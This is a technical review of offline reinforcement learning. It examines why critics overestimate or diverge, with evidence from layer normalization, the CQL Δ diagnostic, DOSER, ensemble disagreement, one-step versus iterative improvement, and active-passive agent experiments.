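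Yue and colleagues prove that in a two-layer network, the kernel between a fixed point and a point moving away from it can grow in proportion to the distance, but stays bounded with layer normalization. They describe their argument connecting this result to SEEM as an intuitive explanation. Bounding the kernel limits how large A's eigenvalues can be but doesn't guarantee that they are negative.

On Walker2d medium-expert data, layer normalization gave a low SEEM and stable Q-values. Weight decay and dropout, two common methods against overfitting, hardly helped. Weight normalization, which separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, helped partly. Batch normalization, which rescales signals using averages over a batch, made the Q-values oscillate. The final scores of Diff-QL on two AntMaze tasks followed a similar order:

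| Change to the critic | Large maze, "play" data | Large maze, "diverse" data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Batch normalization | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Weight normalization | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Layer normalization | 72.7 | 66.5 |

On the "play" data, normalizing only the first hidden layer, or only the first two, gave a score of 0, while normalizing all three gave 72.7. Across six AntMaze tasks, layer normalization raised Diff-QL's average final score from 29.6 to 73.1. The average rose another 7.7 points, to 80.8, when Yue and colleagues also sampled successful trajectories more often while training the actor.

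They then randomly kept only 10% or 1% of the transitions in nine datasets for the three D4RL robots. With 1% of the data, TD3+BC, CQL, IQL and Diff-QL scored only about 50 to 150 points in total over the nine tasks, and the researchers observed divergence in all four methods. Layer normalization raised CQL's total from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228, which is still only about 33 and 25 points per task. Layer normalization made little difference with the full datasets.

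Stable Q-values can accompany lower returns. In the online experiments by Bu and colleagues, 17 of 32 Walker2d runs with ordinary critics failed, compared with none of the 32 runs with layer normalization. But in the 15 pairs where neither run failed, the median return was 85 with layer normalization and 252 without it. The comparison ended at 80,000 steps, so the normalized critics may just have learned more slowly.

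Yue and colleagues state three limits of their analysis. It omits the slowly updated target network that most algorithms use, it does not explain why training reaches a steady state, and it does not extend to online learning, where new data keep changing the kernel. Omitting the target network matters for prediction because its slow updates delay the feedback. In their experiments on reduced datasets, adding a slow target and a second critic helped prevent divergence, and layer normalization then improved performance further.

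### Unlogged actions or the network's generalization?

Yue and colleagues present self-excitation as the primary cause of divergence, whereas the usual emphasis is on unlogged actions. Their formula includes both, because the actions determine which pairs appear in X\* and the network determines how strongly those pairs are linked to the logged ones.

The paper relates this to the "deadly triad", three ingredients that together can cause divergence: bootstrapping, function approximation (estimating values with a network instead of a table) and learning about a policy other than the one that produced the data. With a table, the kernel between logged and unlogged pairs would be zero, so A would have no positive eigenvalue. If the target used pairs very similar to the logged ones, A would be close to (γ − 1)G(X, X), which has no positive eigenvalue either. Without bootstrapping, the target would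 not move.

Self-excitation is therefore better understood as explaining when unlogged actions become dangerous than as a rival explanation. An unlogged action whose value barely responds to training can still have a wrong Q-value, but it won't make Q-values grow without limit. An imitation term, which acts on the actor and doesn't change the critic's architecture, also lowered SEEM on Walker2d, which is consistent with this reading.

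The 1% datasets provide better evidence that generalization can cause divergence without unlogged actions. IQL diverged on them too, although its targets never use an action proposed by the actor. When most transitions are missing, the next state in a transition rarely appears as the starting state of another. The networks must estimate its value without training on it, so the target depends on generalization even if it uses no unlogged actions. With a complete log, training usually updates the next state's value directly.

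Later work tested whether layer normalization also makes the critic prefer familiar actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes critics trained with the recorded next action in every target, so no unlogged action entered training. A policy then learned to choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The table gives the average size of the actions as a share of the maximum:

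| Dataset | Highest-valued, ordinary critic | Highest-valued, layer normalization | Logged actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| Pen cloned | 99% | 99% | 84% |
| AntMaze umaze diverse | 99% | 99% | 81% |
| AntMaze ultra diverse | 98% | 98% | 81% |

Layer normalization hardly changed which actions the critic rated highest. It can stop the Q-values from diverging and still leave an extreme action with the highest value, which would produce a stable but inflated curve. On Hopper, the average action size differs greatly from that of the logged actions, though this does not prove that each action was outside the support.

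The paper's remedy combines layer normalization with larger rewards and low target values for actions far outside the permitted range. In a small regression example, multiplying the outputs by 100 weakened the kernel's link between a point at the edge of the data and points beyond it, and predictions outside the data fell relative to those inside. This result supports the claim that generalization affects overestimation. The table shows that preventing divergence is not enough to correct overestimation.

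*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in online learning. Rewarding the actor for varying its actions more made the critic evaluate poorly covered actions more often, which caused divergence. Layer normalization prevented the divergence but did not fully solve the problem with unfamiliar actions.

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the neural tangent kernel to bound how much the Q-value of a logged action can differ from that of a nearby unlogged one. This gives a theoretical reason to trust Q-values more for actions near the logged ones than for distant ones. However, the proof applies to infinitely wide two-layer networks, so it doesn't give a safe distance for an ordinary critic.

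The optimizer can also determine whether a critic diverges. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdamO* that earlier theories relied mainly on SGD and neglected Adam's internal averages. The earlier work by Yue and colleagues did analyze Adam, but only the late growth of a network whose gradients already pointed along its weights. *AdamO* derives an exact stability condition for Adam, again assuming that the kernel and the target actions have stopped changing. For small learning rates, training is stable if every eigenvalue of a matrix like A, but with the kernel weighted by Adam's step sizes, has a negative real part.

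In an illustration by Qiao and colleagues, TD3+BC met the condition on Walker2d medium-expert data, and its critic loss converged. On human demonstrations of the pen-turning task, it violated the condition and the loss diverged. They then replaced only the critic's optimizer with AdamO, a version of Adam that keeps the rows or columns of each weight matrix close to perpendicular. TD3+BC's score on the pen task rose from −4.1 to 83.1.

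With the new optimizer, TD3+BC's average score on nine robot datasets, each reduced to 10,000 samples, rose from 29.6 to 66.1, while five other algorithms gained about 6 to 7 points. TD3+BC's large gain is evidence that training dynamics can cause failure even when the data and the actor's objective stay the same. But the actor learns from the critic, so a new optimizer can also change which actions enter the targets. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from this effect rather than from better generalization.

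## Comparing the critic's values for logged and unlogged actions

In the layer normalization experiments, the actions with the highest Q-values were extreme ones. Subtracting the logged actions' Q-values from theirs measures how much higher the critic's estimates are for these extreme actions, which can't be determined from the size of the actions alone. The difference indicates where an unconstrained actor would move if it followed the critic, and computing it requires only the log and the critic.

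### Random actions against logged ones

Kumar and colleagues define the measurement in an appendix to the CQL paper. In each logged state, they draw N random actions, uniformly from the whole range the task allows. They take the highest Q-value among these and subtract the Q-value of the logged action:

Δ = average over the data of [max Q(s, a′ᵢ) − Q(s, a)], with i running from 1 to N

Here is an example with three logged states and four random actions in each:

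| State | Q-values of the random actions | Highest | Q-value of the logged action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 210, 290, 180 | 290 | 300 | −10 |
| 2 | 150, 340, 90, 200 | 340 | 280 | +60 |
| 3 | 250, 140, 305, 220 | 305 | 310 | −5 |

The average difference is +15, although the critic gives the highest value to the logged action in two of the three states. The share of states with a positive difference is therefore also worth reporting.

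A positive Δ can be correct, because some unlogged actions are better than the logged ones. Suppose half the logged actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, and the random draws nearly always include an action worth 10. A perfect critic would then give a difference of about +5 on average. If the log comes from a near-optimal expert, a random action can be only slightly better than the logged one, so a large positive Δ is hard to explain without an error in the critic.

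Δ also depends on N, so it can be compared between two critics only at the same N. If the Q-values of random actions in a state are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, the highest of 10 is about 77 above the mean, and the highest of 100 is about 125 above it.

### BEAR and CQL on Hopper

Kumar and colleagues plotted Δ during training on two Hopper datasets:

| Dataset | BEAR | CQL |
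|---|---|---|
| Expert | Always positive and rising; returns eventually fell | Generally negative; returns did not fall |
| Medium | Positive but smaller; returns fluctuated without a sudden fall | Generally negative |

BEAR's result on the expert data is more worrying than its result on the medium data. A perfect critic should have a larger Δ on the medium data, because the medium policy leaves more room for improvement, but BEAR's critic had a larger Δ on the expert data.

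A reader could easily miss this problem in a table of scores. In the CQL paper's table, BEAR scores 110.3 on Hopper expert and CQL scores 109.9. As with the value gaps, the BEAR score may come from different agents.

CQL's negative Δ values don't show that the logged actions are better, because CQL trains the critic to reduce almost exactly what Δ measures. Its penalty lowers a smooth version of the maximum Q-value over all actions and raises the Q-values of logged actions. A negative Δ therefore shows that the penalty worked, but a strong enough penalty would make Δ negative even where an unlogged action was better.

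Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty weight α makes the difference between the average values of logged and penalized actions larger than it would be without any error. In the earlier example with 80% action A and 20% action B, a penalty that falls entirely on B lowers B's value by 4α in one update and raises A's by α. The average value over logged actions doesn't change, because 0.8 × α − 0.2 × 4α = 0, so B's value falls by 4α relative to that average.

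Kumar and colleagues suggest that a continuously growing Δ may precede a drop in performance. Their evidence comes from one constrained algorithm on one robot, and a critic that is getting worse in other ways could cause both the growth and the drop.

### Why constraining the actor leaves the error in the critic

A policy constraint such as BEAR's keeps unlogged actions out of the targets, but training on logged actions still changes the critic's values for unlogged ones because both depend on the same weights. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sharing weights in this way causes more errors when the data are narrow, which fits the larger Δ on expert data.

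The error does no harm while the constraint holds. But an actor that balances Q-values against closeness to the log will move further as the critic's slope increases. TD3+BC gives the Q-value a weight of λ. If Q rises by g per unit of distance from the logged action, the best distance is λg/2. Doubling the slope at a fixed λ therefore doubles how far the actor moves, without any change to the constraint.

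An actor can therefore choose likely actions even when the critic has a large positive Δ. This combination is safe only while the constraint holds the actor back. Training that actor further with a weaker constraint, or training a new actor on the same critic, could lead to the choice of actions that the critic overvalues.

### Peaks that random actions miss

A negative Δ can also be false reassurance, because a few random actions may miss a narrow region of inflated values. Suppose the critic has one false peak, which covers a tenth of the range in each action dimension:

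| Action dimensions | Chance that one random action lands on the peak | Random actions needed for an even chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 |
| 3 (Hopper) | 0.1% | 693 |
| 6 (HalfCheetah) | 1 in a million | about 693,000 |
| 24 (simulated hand) | 1 in 10²⁴ | about 7 × 10²³ |

An actor follows the slope of the Q-value, so it can reach a peak that random sampling would almost never find. Random sampling is better at detecting a broad rise towards extreme actions, because when actions have many dimensions, most random ones are extreme in at least one. With 24 dimensions, only about 8% of random actions stay within the middle 90% of the range in every dimension.

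The same difficulty arises when training CQL, because CQL estimates its smooth maximum from samples. Kumar and colleagues found that a variant which weights actions by the previous policy was more stable on the 24-dimensional hand. The variant scored 55.8 on the pen task with human demonstrations, against 37.5 for the standard version. A similar change would improve the diagnostic. It would add the actor's own actions to the random ones, then move each candidate a few gradient steps toward higher Q-values before taking the maximum.

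### How DOSER sorts unlogged actions

Δ treats all unlogged actions alike. The method that Wang and colleagues propose in *Beyond Penalization*, called DOSER, tries to separate the promising ones from the harmful ones. It uses the diffusion reconstruction error described earlier, together with a dynamics model, a network trained on the log to predict the next state from a state and an action. For each action of the learned policy, the sorting works as follows:

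1. If the action's reconstruction error is below the threshold, the action counts as in-distribution.
2. Otherwise, the dynamics model predicts the state that the action leads to. If a second diffusion model, trained on logged states, reconstructs that state badly, the action is "detrimental".
3. If the predicted state is familiar, DOSER draws ten actions from its model of the behavior policy, picks the one with the highest Q-value and predicts where that one leads.
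4. The unlogged action is "beneficial" if the value network V rates its predicted state at least as highly as the other one, and "detrimental" if not.

The last step compares the values of the next states but leaves out the immediate reward. Suppose the unlogged action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 101, while the alternative earns 5 and leads to a state worth 100. At γ = 0.99, the returns are about 100 and 104, so the unlogged action is worse, yet DOSER would label it beneficial.

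Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 states from the log, classified the trained policy's action in each, and plotted the Q-values by category. The beneficial actions had clearly higher Q-values, and the detrimental ones were concentrated at the low end. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that beneficial actions lead the policy towards regions of higher value.

### Testing the labels against something other than the critic

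The plot cannot show that the beneficial actions are good, because the training objective itself pushes the categories apart. It pulls the Q-values of detrimental actions towards the lowest possible return, which is −366 on HalfCheetah. For beneficial actions, the target is 0.9 times the sum of the best in-distribution action's Q-value and the difference in V between the two predicted states. If that Q-value is 500 and the difference is 20, the target is 468. The two loss terms that impose these targets have small weights, so the Q-values need not reach them, but some separation would appear even if the labels were wrong.

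A direct test would compare the realized returns of the unlogged action and the best in-distribution action from the same logged state, which would show how often "beneficial" is correct. Wang and colleagues instead ran whole policies, comparing DOSER with two reduced versions on nine datasets for the three robots:

| Treatment of unlogged actions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Penalize all of them | 91.6 |
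| Penalize only the detrimental ones | 92.1 |
| Penalize the detrimental ones and raise the targets of the beneficial ones | 93.2 |

These scores come from real returns, so they do not depend on the critic's value estimates. The gain from sorting is small, though. Penalizing only the detrimental actions scored lower than penalizing all out-of-support actions on three of the nine datasets. The full method's largest gain over the uniform penalty was 4.2 points, on HalfCheetah medium-replay.

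Wang and colleagues found more specific support by replacing the fully trained dynamics model, which had 100,000 training steps, with copies saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps. Performance fell on both HalfCheetah datasets they tested. On medium-replay, using a poorly trained model could give worse results than penalizing every unlogged action. The labels must therefore contain some real information, but we still don't know how many individual labels are correct.

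Wang and colleagues also trained five dynamics models and labeled an action detrimental when the variance of the five predictions exceeded the 99th percentile of the variance on logged data. Fewer than 5% of actions exceeded this threshold, and performance did not noticeably improve. They suggest that the model generalizes well to moderately unfamiliar actions, but also that five models may be too few to capture the uncertainty. All five learned from the same log, so they could also agree on a wrong prediction.

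### Disagreement between critics

The same idea applies to critics. Many offline algorithms already train two, which makes disagreement cheap to measure. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard deviation of the two Q-values, which simplifies to

disagreement = ½ |Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)|

If the critics estimate a logged action at 290 and 310, their disagreement is 10, half the gap between the two values. For an unlogged action estimated at 250 and 410, it is 80. The critics start from different random weights. Training brings their values together for logged actions but has no direct effect on their values for unlogged ones, which can remain far apart. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports that Q-values varied more between critics for out-of-distribution actions than for in-distribution ones.

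Disagreement between critics therefore indicates a lack of data rather than overestimation. If the true value is 300 and both critics estimate 400, they agree exactly but overestimate by 100. Such shared errors are likely because critics usually learn from the same log and often from the same targets. They also caused the ensembles to fail in the 2020 comparison. *BCPPO* (2026), which uses several critics to make online learning safer, cautions that its formal result on their variance assumes independent critics and does not by itself show that the variance can detect out-of-distribution data. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) argues that training all critics towards one shared pessimistic target can even produce optimistic values.

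Critics' Q-values can also be too similar for unlogged actions near the data when the Q-values slope in the same direction around a logged action. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) identifies this problem in large ensembles.

Randomness can have the opposite effect. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) notes that variance between critics doesn't distinguish unfamiliar data from inherently noisy outcomes. The problem is more obvious for critics that predict a distribution of returns, because random samples from two identical critics would still differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, avoid this by giving both critics the same next actions and random noise before comparing their sampled returns.

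The size of the disagreement is hard to interpret without a reference, because a value of 0.5 may indicate high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another (Upadhyay, 2026, *UNIQ*). UNIQ measures disagreement about the values of states, not actions, and divides it by a high quantile of the prediction errors on held-out transitions. In a test with one training run, removing this scaling lowered the score on Hopper medium-replay from 59.3 to 16.1. The signal was weaker on HalfCheetah, which Upadhyay attributes to smoother dynamics and more even coverage. For actions, a simple reference is the disagreement on held-out logged actions, as for likelihoods.

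Disagreement between two critics can reflect the variation between training runs fairly well, even though two is a small sample. In online experiments on 18 control tasks with ten runs each, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that early disagreement between a run's two critics predicted how much Q-values would later differ between runs (R² = 0.77). Some of this relationship may come from scale, since tasks with larger Q-values tend to have larger differences of both kinds. The experiment also doesn't show that disagreement predicts error, because separate runs can all be wrong in the same way.

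Zhang and colleagues do compare Q-values with realized returns. They shift each action used in training a short distance in the direction that raises the mean Q-value minus the disagreement. They then run the trained policies from 1,000 randomly selected states and compare the average return with the critic's estimate. For TD3+BC on HalfCheetah, the results were:

| Dataset | Error, original | Error, shifted actions | Score, original | Score, shifted actions |
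|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 132.9 | 17.5 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Medium-replay | 149.8 | 15.8 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| Medium-expert | 341.4 | 16.4 | 90.7 | 92.1 |

The errors fell by about 87% to 95%, but the scores hardly changed, perhaps because the original critic already ranked the relevant actions well enough. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of disagreement between the critics. With two critics, the mean minus half the absolute difference equals the lower of the two Q-values, so the shift moves actions towards those whose lower Q-value is high.

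Disagreement is most useful together with Δ. In each state, a researcher can compare the disagreement at the random action with the highest Q-value to the disagreement at the logged action. If the first is much larger, the high value is probably extrapolation. If the two are similar, the action may be good or the critics may share an error, and the only way to find out is to run the action, which is rarely possible in a hospital. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a critic that estimates values for 25 treatments but has training targets only for the treatments that patients received. The method uses the gap between the critic's two outputs to help rank treatments, and the paper warns that this gap is not a "clinical-safety probability".

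## Experiments that isolate the cause of overestimation

A value gap shows that a critic's estimates are too high, but it leaves at least two explanations open. The critic may be inaccurate because the policy has moved away from the data, or repeatedly improving the policy against the same estimates may have steered it toward actions the critic overestimates. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one part of training and hold the rest fixed.

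### Two tests from 2021

Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran two such tests in 2021, when most offline algorithms alternated between updating the critic and the actor. They trained an iterative algorithm of this kind on the HalfCheetah medium dataset, with a penalty of weight α on KL(π‖β).

To test the effect of distance, they took 90 policies from various points in training, with various penalties and random seeds. For each policy, they trained a new critic from scratch on 1,000 new trajectories collected with a clone of the behavior policy. They took 1,000 state-action pairs from the original log, ran the policy three times from each pair, and compared the average return with the new critic's prediction.

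The values had a higher mean squared error for policies further from the data, as measured by KL(π‖β), and the error generally grew during training. A large α limited the error. Policies exploiting the critic's errors can't explain this result, because no policy had trained against the critic that evaluated it. All the tested actions came from the log, so the errors must have entered through the actions the policy would take later.

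Squared error does not show whether a critic's estimates are too high or too low, so the other test tracked the value gap, again for 1,000 pairs with three runs each. The critic that had trained the policy overestimated, but an independently trained critic did not show the same upward bias. The independent critic's squared error also tended to grow as the policy moved away from the data.

Distance from the data therefore seems to make value estimates less accurate in general, while the upward bias seems to come from optimizing a policy against one particular critic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the second problem "iterative error exploitation".

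### A fixed error as a false reward

Their explanation starts from the critic's failure to satisfy its own target equation exactly. If ε(*s*, *a*) is the remaining error and *a′* is the policy's next action, then

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of Q̂(s′, a′) + ε(s, a)

The error occupies the same place as the reward. Substituting the equation into itself, step after step, gives

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + average of (ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …)

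where Q is the true value and ε₀, ε₁, … are the errors at the pairs the policy goes through. A policy that maximizes Q̂ is therefore maximizing r + ε, as if the errors were extra reward.

Suppose a robot can run in a logged style that earns 3 per step, or in an unlogged style that earns 2.8 and has a critic error of +0.5 at every step. At γ = 0.99, the critic correctly values always running in the logged style at 300, but it values always running in the unlogged style at 330 when the true value is 280. Switching to the unlogged style therefore lowers the return by 20 and produces a value gap of +50.

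A single step of improvement is less risky. A critic that evaluates the behavior policy values an unlogged action as if the robot returned to the logged style right afterward, which gives 2.8 + 0.5 + 0.99 × 300 = 300.3. The false advantage is 0.3 instead of 30, and even a weak penalty could outweigh it. But once the policy has partly switched, a critic trained on the new policy also includes the error at later steps, so the advantage grows.

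An independently trained critic has different errors. The policy has moved to actions where the original critic's error, ε, is positive. If the new critic's errors are unrelated to ε, they are as likely to be negative as positive for those actions, though they can still be large.

The derivation assumes that ε is the same for every policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that strong correlation across policies would be enough, and they expect it because each new critic learns from the same data and starts from the previous critic's weights.

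They also built a small grid world in which the assumption holds exactly. The agent knows the transition dynamics and estimates only the rewards, from 100 trajectories of 100 steps. One corner always gives a reward of 1, and the states along two walls give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A wall state that appears four times in the data has a 16% chance of a positive average reward. In the run they illustrate, the policy's true value peaked after one step of improvement, and later steps exploited the overestimated states.

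Repeated improvement did much better than a single step when the behavior policy went towards the walls more often. The extra visits made the estimates near the walls more accurate. The behavior policy also reached the good corner less often, so its own values carried less information about it.

### One step of improvement against many

If repeated exploitation does the damage, stopping early should help. The one-step algorithm of Brandfonbrener and colleagues trains a critic to evaluate the behavior policy, then trains a policy against that critic without updating the critic again. A multi-step version repeats the cycle five times, and the iterative version makes two critic updates for every policy update. All three used the same type of KL penalty, and the researchers chose its weight from six values by testing policies in the simulator. The D4RL scores are averages over ten training runs:

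| Dataset | One step | Five steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| HalfCheetah random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
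| Walker2d random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The one-step algorithm clearly outperformed the iterative one on the medium datasets, but the iterative algorithm did better on random HalfCheetah data. This is consistent with the grid-world results, since random actions cover more of the possibilities and the value of behaving randomly is little help in learning to run well. When random and medium trajectories were mixed, a surprisingly small share of medium data was enough for the one-step algorithm to overtake the iterative one.

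The one-step algorithm usually worked best with a weaker penalty than the others, so a tighter constraint is unlikely to explain its advantage. However, these results are outdated as a ranking of algorithms, because the iterative version used only one critic and lacked the common safeguard of taking the lower of two estimates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also report that one-step algorithms beat most of the scores published with D4RL, but this is weaker evidence than the table because they trained on a later release of the datasets.

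Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, also evaluated the behavior policy only once and got competitive results on part of D4RL. However, they penalized high critic values for unlogged actions, so the results don't show what a single step achieves without pessimism.

### Two agents that learn from the same data

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) extends the concurrent experiment from the BCQ paper into a series of controls. An active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its own experience. A passive agent with the same architecture but different initial weights trains on the same batches in the same order, and plays only for evaluation. Both use Double DQN, a version of DQN designed to reduce maximization bias.

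Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some of its values, and the overestimation kept growing.

To see whether bootstrapping was responsible, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced parts of the passive agent's targets with the active agent's, on four games:

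| Who chooses the next action in the target | Who supplies its value | Passive values compared with active ones |
|---|---|---|
| Passive agent | Passive agent | Too high |
| Passive agent | Active agent | About equal |
| Active agent | Passive agent | Too low |
| Active agent | Active agent | Not too high |

The passive agent still performed substantially worse in all four versions. In the last version, both networks received identical targets, which were good enough for the active agent to learn from. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies overestimation but isn't the main cause of the failure. They compare the passive network's values with the active network's rather than with realized returns, so values that are about equal may still be wrong. Values that are similar overall can also include errors for individual actions, and one overvalued action is enough to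 change what the agent does.

A stricter version removes the difference in initial weights. The researchers trained one agent normally, copied it, and stopped training the original. The copy then trained on data from the original's continued play. Although the copy started with the same good policy that generated the data, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The collapse also occurred after replacing Q-learning with plain regression on the returns that followed each logged action, which uses neither bootstrapping nor a maximum over actions. The copy learned to predict those returns well, but it misjudged and sometimes overestimated actions that the original rarely took. If a policy acts at random 1% of the time in a game with 18 actions, each action it doesn't prefer in a given state makes up only about 0.06% of the data for that state.

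Choosing the best action under these estimates is also a single step of improvement, but it failed badly here. The one-step algorithm of Brandfonbrener and colleagues had a KL penalty, while the Atari agent could choose any action. Taking only one step is therefore not enough when the critic is inaccurate for rare actions and the policy is unconstrained.

Other controls point to the coverage of actions and to how the network generalizes:

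- The passive agent came closer to the active one when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself, which repeated some actions but added no new ones, made no substantial difference.
- Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, which rules out too little training.
- When the two networks shared every layer except the last, the passive agent did as well as the active one.
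- When the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games.

In both the last experiment and the test with identical targets, the passive network learned from the active network's values, but in the target test each update covered only the logged action. Much of the difference between the two results seems to come from information about the other actions.

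The gap also fell substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) describes a version in which the passive agent generates 10% of the data and both agents train on all of it. The passive agent still did significantly worse, so a small share of its own data reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

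### Newer experiments that vary one cause

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the active-passive comparison on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its actor and critic on trajectories generated by that model. Passive agents often did worse, and their models' predictions were less accurate in the states they visited. To test whether the inaccurate model caused the deficit, the researchers gave the passive agent an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step. The deficit nearly vanished on a hopping task but remained large on a four-legged robot, so model inaccuracy can't be the whole explanation. They measured scores and model errors, not value gaps, so the results are evidence about why offline agents fail but only indirect evidence about overestimation.

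Errors can also accumulate when the data cover every action. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of DQN on a "combination lock", a row of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the states and actions uniformly. One version used ordinary one-step targets, and the other used targets that add up 64 logged rewards before using an estimate. With 4,096 states, information from the goal has to pass through about 4,096 one-step backups, or 64 of the longer ones. If each backup added an error of 0.01, the total at the start would be about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with the longer ones.

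The two versions had similar errors against their own targets, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true values, and these grew with distance from the goal. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence of accurate values. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. The experiment shows that bootstrapping can compound errors without any unlogged actions, but the results give only the size of the errors, not whether the value estimates were too high.

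Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, separated the effect of target quality from that of the capacity of the network learning the targets. During online training, they fitted a passive critic to the targets of a main critic and varied the width of each. Widening the main critic reduced the error on held-out transitions much more than widening the passive one. This is consistent with the Atari result, in which good targets were not enough, because held-out transitions from the same source as the training data contain few of the rare actions that misled the Atari agents.

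Lin and colleagues come closest to isolating the search for errors. They froze an imitation actor, let it propose *N* actions in each state, and took the one that an IQL critic valued most. On Cube Double, only *N* changed:

| Actions proposed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5.3% | 69.3% | 77.1% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 62.4% |

Choosing at random among 32 proposals succeeded only 6.7% of the time, so the critic's ranking was very useful. But giving the same critic more than four proposals to rank made the results worse. The best number of proposals, *N*, varies by task. On a puzzle, success rose until *N* = 16.

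In the puzzle task, Lin and colleagues also compared the frozen actor with one that had trained on the critic's values. With the best *N* for each, the frozen actor's success rate was 78.2% (standard deviation 7.7 points) and the other's was 71.6% (10.6 points), so the difference was smaller than either standard deviation. They interpret it as support for a feedback loop between actor and critic. But an IQL critic never uses the actor's actions, so this comparison can't test a loop that runs through the critic's targets.

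### Causes that remain mixed together

Even the controlled experiments change more than one thing at a time:

| Design | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|
| New critic for each of 90 policies | Distance from the data and other differences between the policies, such as how long they had trained |
| Training critic against independent critic | New data, new initial weights, and a policy that stays fixed while the critic learns |
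| One step against many | Fewer rounds of improvement and targets that contain only logged actions |
| Active and passive agents | Poor coverage of actions and the network's way of generalizing, since the failure seems to require both |
| Combination lock | Fewer backups and differences in data, since each method used whichever of two datasets suited it better |
| More proposals from a frozen actor | Overvalued actions inside the support and a greater chance of proposing one outside it |

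For the frozen actor, the second effect could be large. If 5% of proposals lie outside the support, the chance that at least one is outside it rises from 19% with four proposals to 81% with 32. Scoring the likelihood of the selected actions at each *N* would help distinguish the two effects. The multi-stage method of Choi and colleagues partly fixes the comparison of one step with many, because its later actors repeat the improvement without changing the critic's targets.

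The independent critic matters most for the claim about repeated exploitation. A researcher could extend this control by training four critics for each saved policy, one for each combination of data (original or new) and starting weights (inherited or fresh), while keeping the policy fixed. If fresh weights removed the bias even on the original data, the inherited weights would be the likely cause. If only new data removed it, the policy would have been exploiting errors that come from the log, and retraining the critic on that log would not help.

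## Whether support constraints keep agents where their value estimates hold

Support constraints are meant to keep an agent inside the support, where its Q-values should be accurate, and accurate Q-values should lead to higher returns. The constraint may fail to keep the agent inside the support, the Q-values may be inaccurate even there, or accurate Q-values may not raise returns. A benchmark score combines the effects of all three possible failures.

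### The bound behind the claim

Kumar and colleagues put the claim in mathematical form when they introduced BEAR. For any set of allowed policies, they bound how far the final policy's return can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × [Cδ + α(1 − γ)/γ]

Here δ is the error left by one backup under the worst allowed policy in each logged state, averaged over those states. C measures how far the allowed policies can drift from the logged states, and equals 1 if the only allowed policy is the behavior policy. α is the value lost in a backup because the constraint excludes some good actions. At γ = 0.99, the bound becomes 9,900Cδ + 100α.

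A tight constraint keeps C small but makes α large, and a loose one does the opposite. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose allowing every policy that chooses only actions inside the support, however often it chooses each one.

The bound is loose. With C = 1, α = 0 and an error of only 0.01 per backup, it permits a shortfall of 99. It also assumes that Q-values are accurate inside the support. Kumar and colleagues argue that a large network should fit all supported actions about equally well, including the rare ones. The Atari experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues are evidence against this, because a network misjudged actions that were rare in its data, though whether those actions belong to the support depends on the threshold. Kumar and colleagues also tried giving rare actions more weight in the critic's loss, which is consistent with their theory, but it did not help much on the two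 robots they tested.

Their measurements of the value gap give the claim mixed support. On medium-quality data for Walker2d and a four-legged robot, BEAR's gaps were better behaved than BCQ's, which diverged downwards on Walker2d. But BCQ stayed closer to the logged behavior than BEAR did, so staying close was not enough to make its values accurate. A year later, the CQL paper found that BEAR overestimated values by 1,399 on one Hopper dataset.

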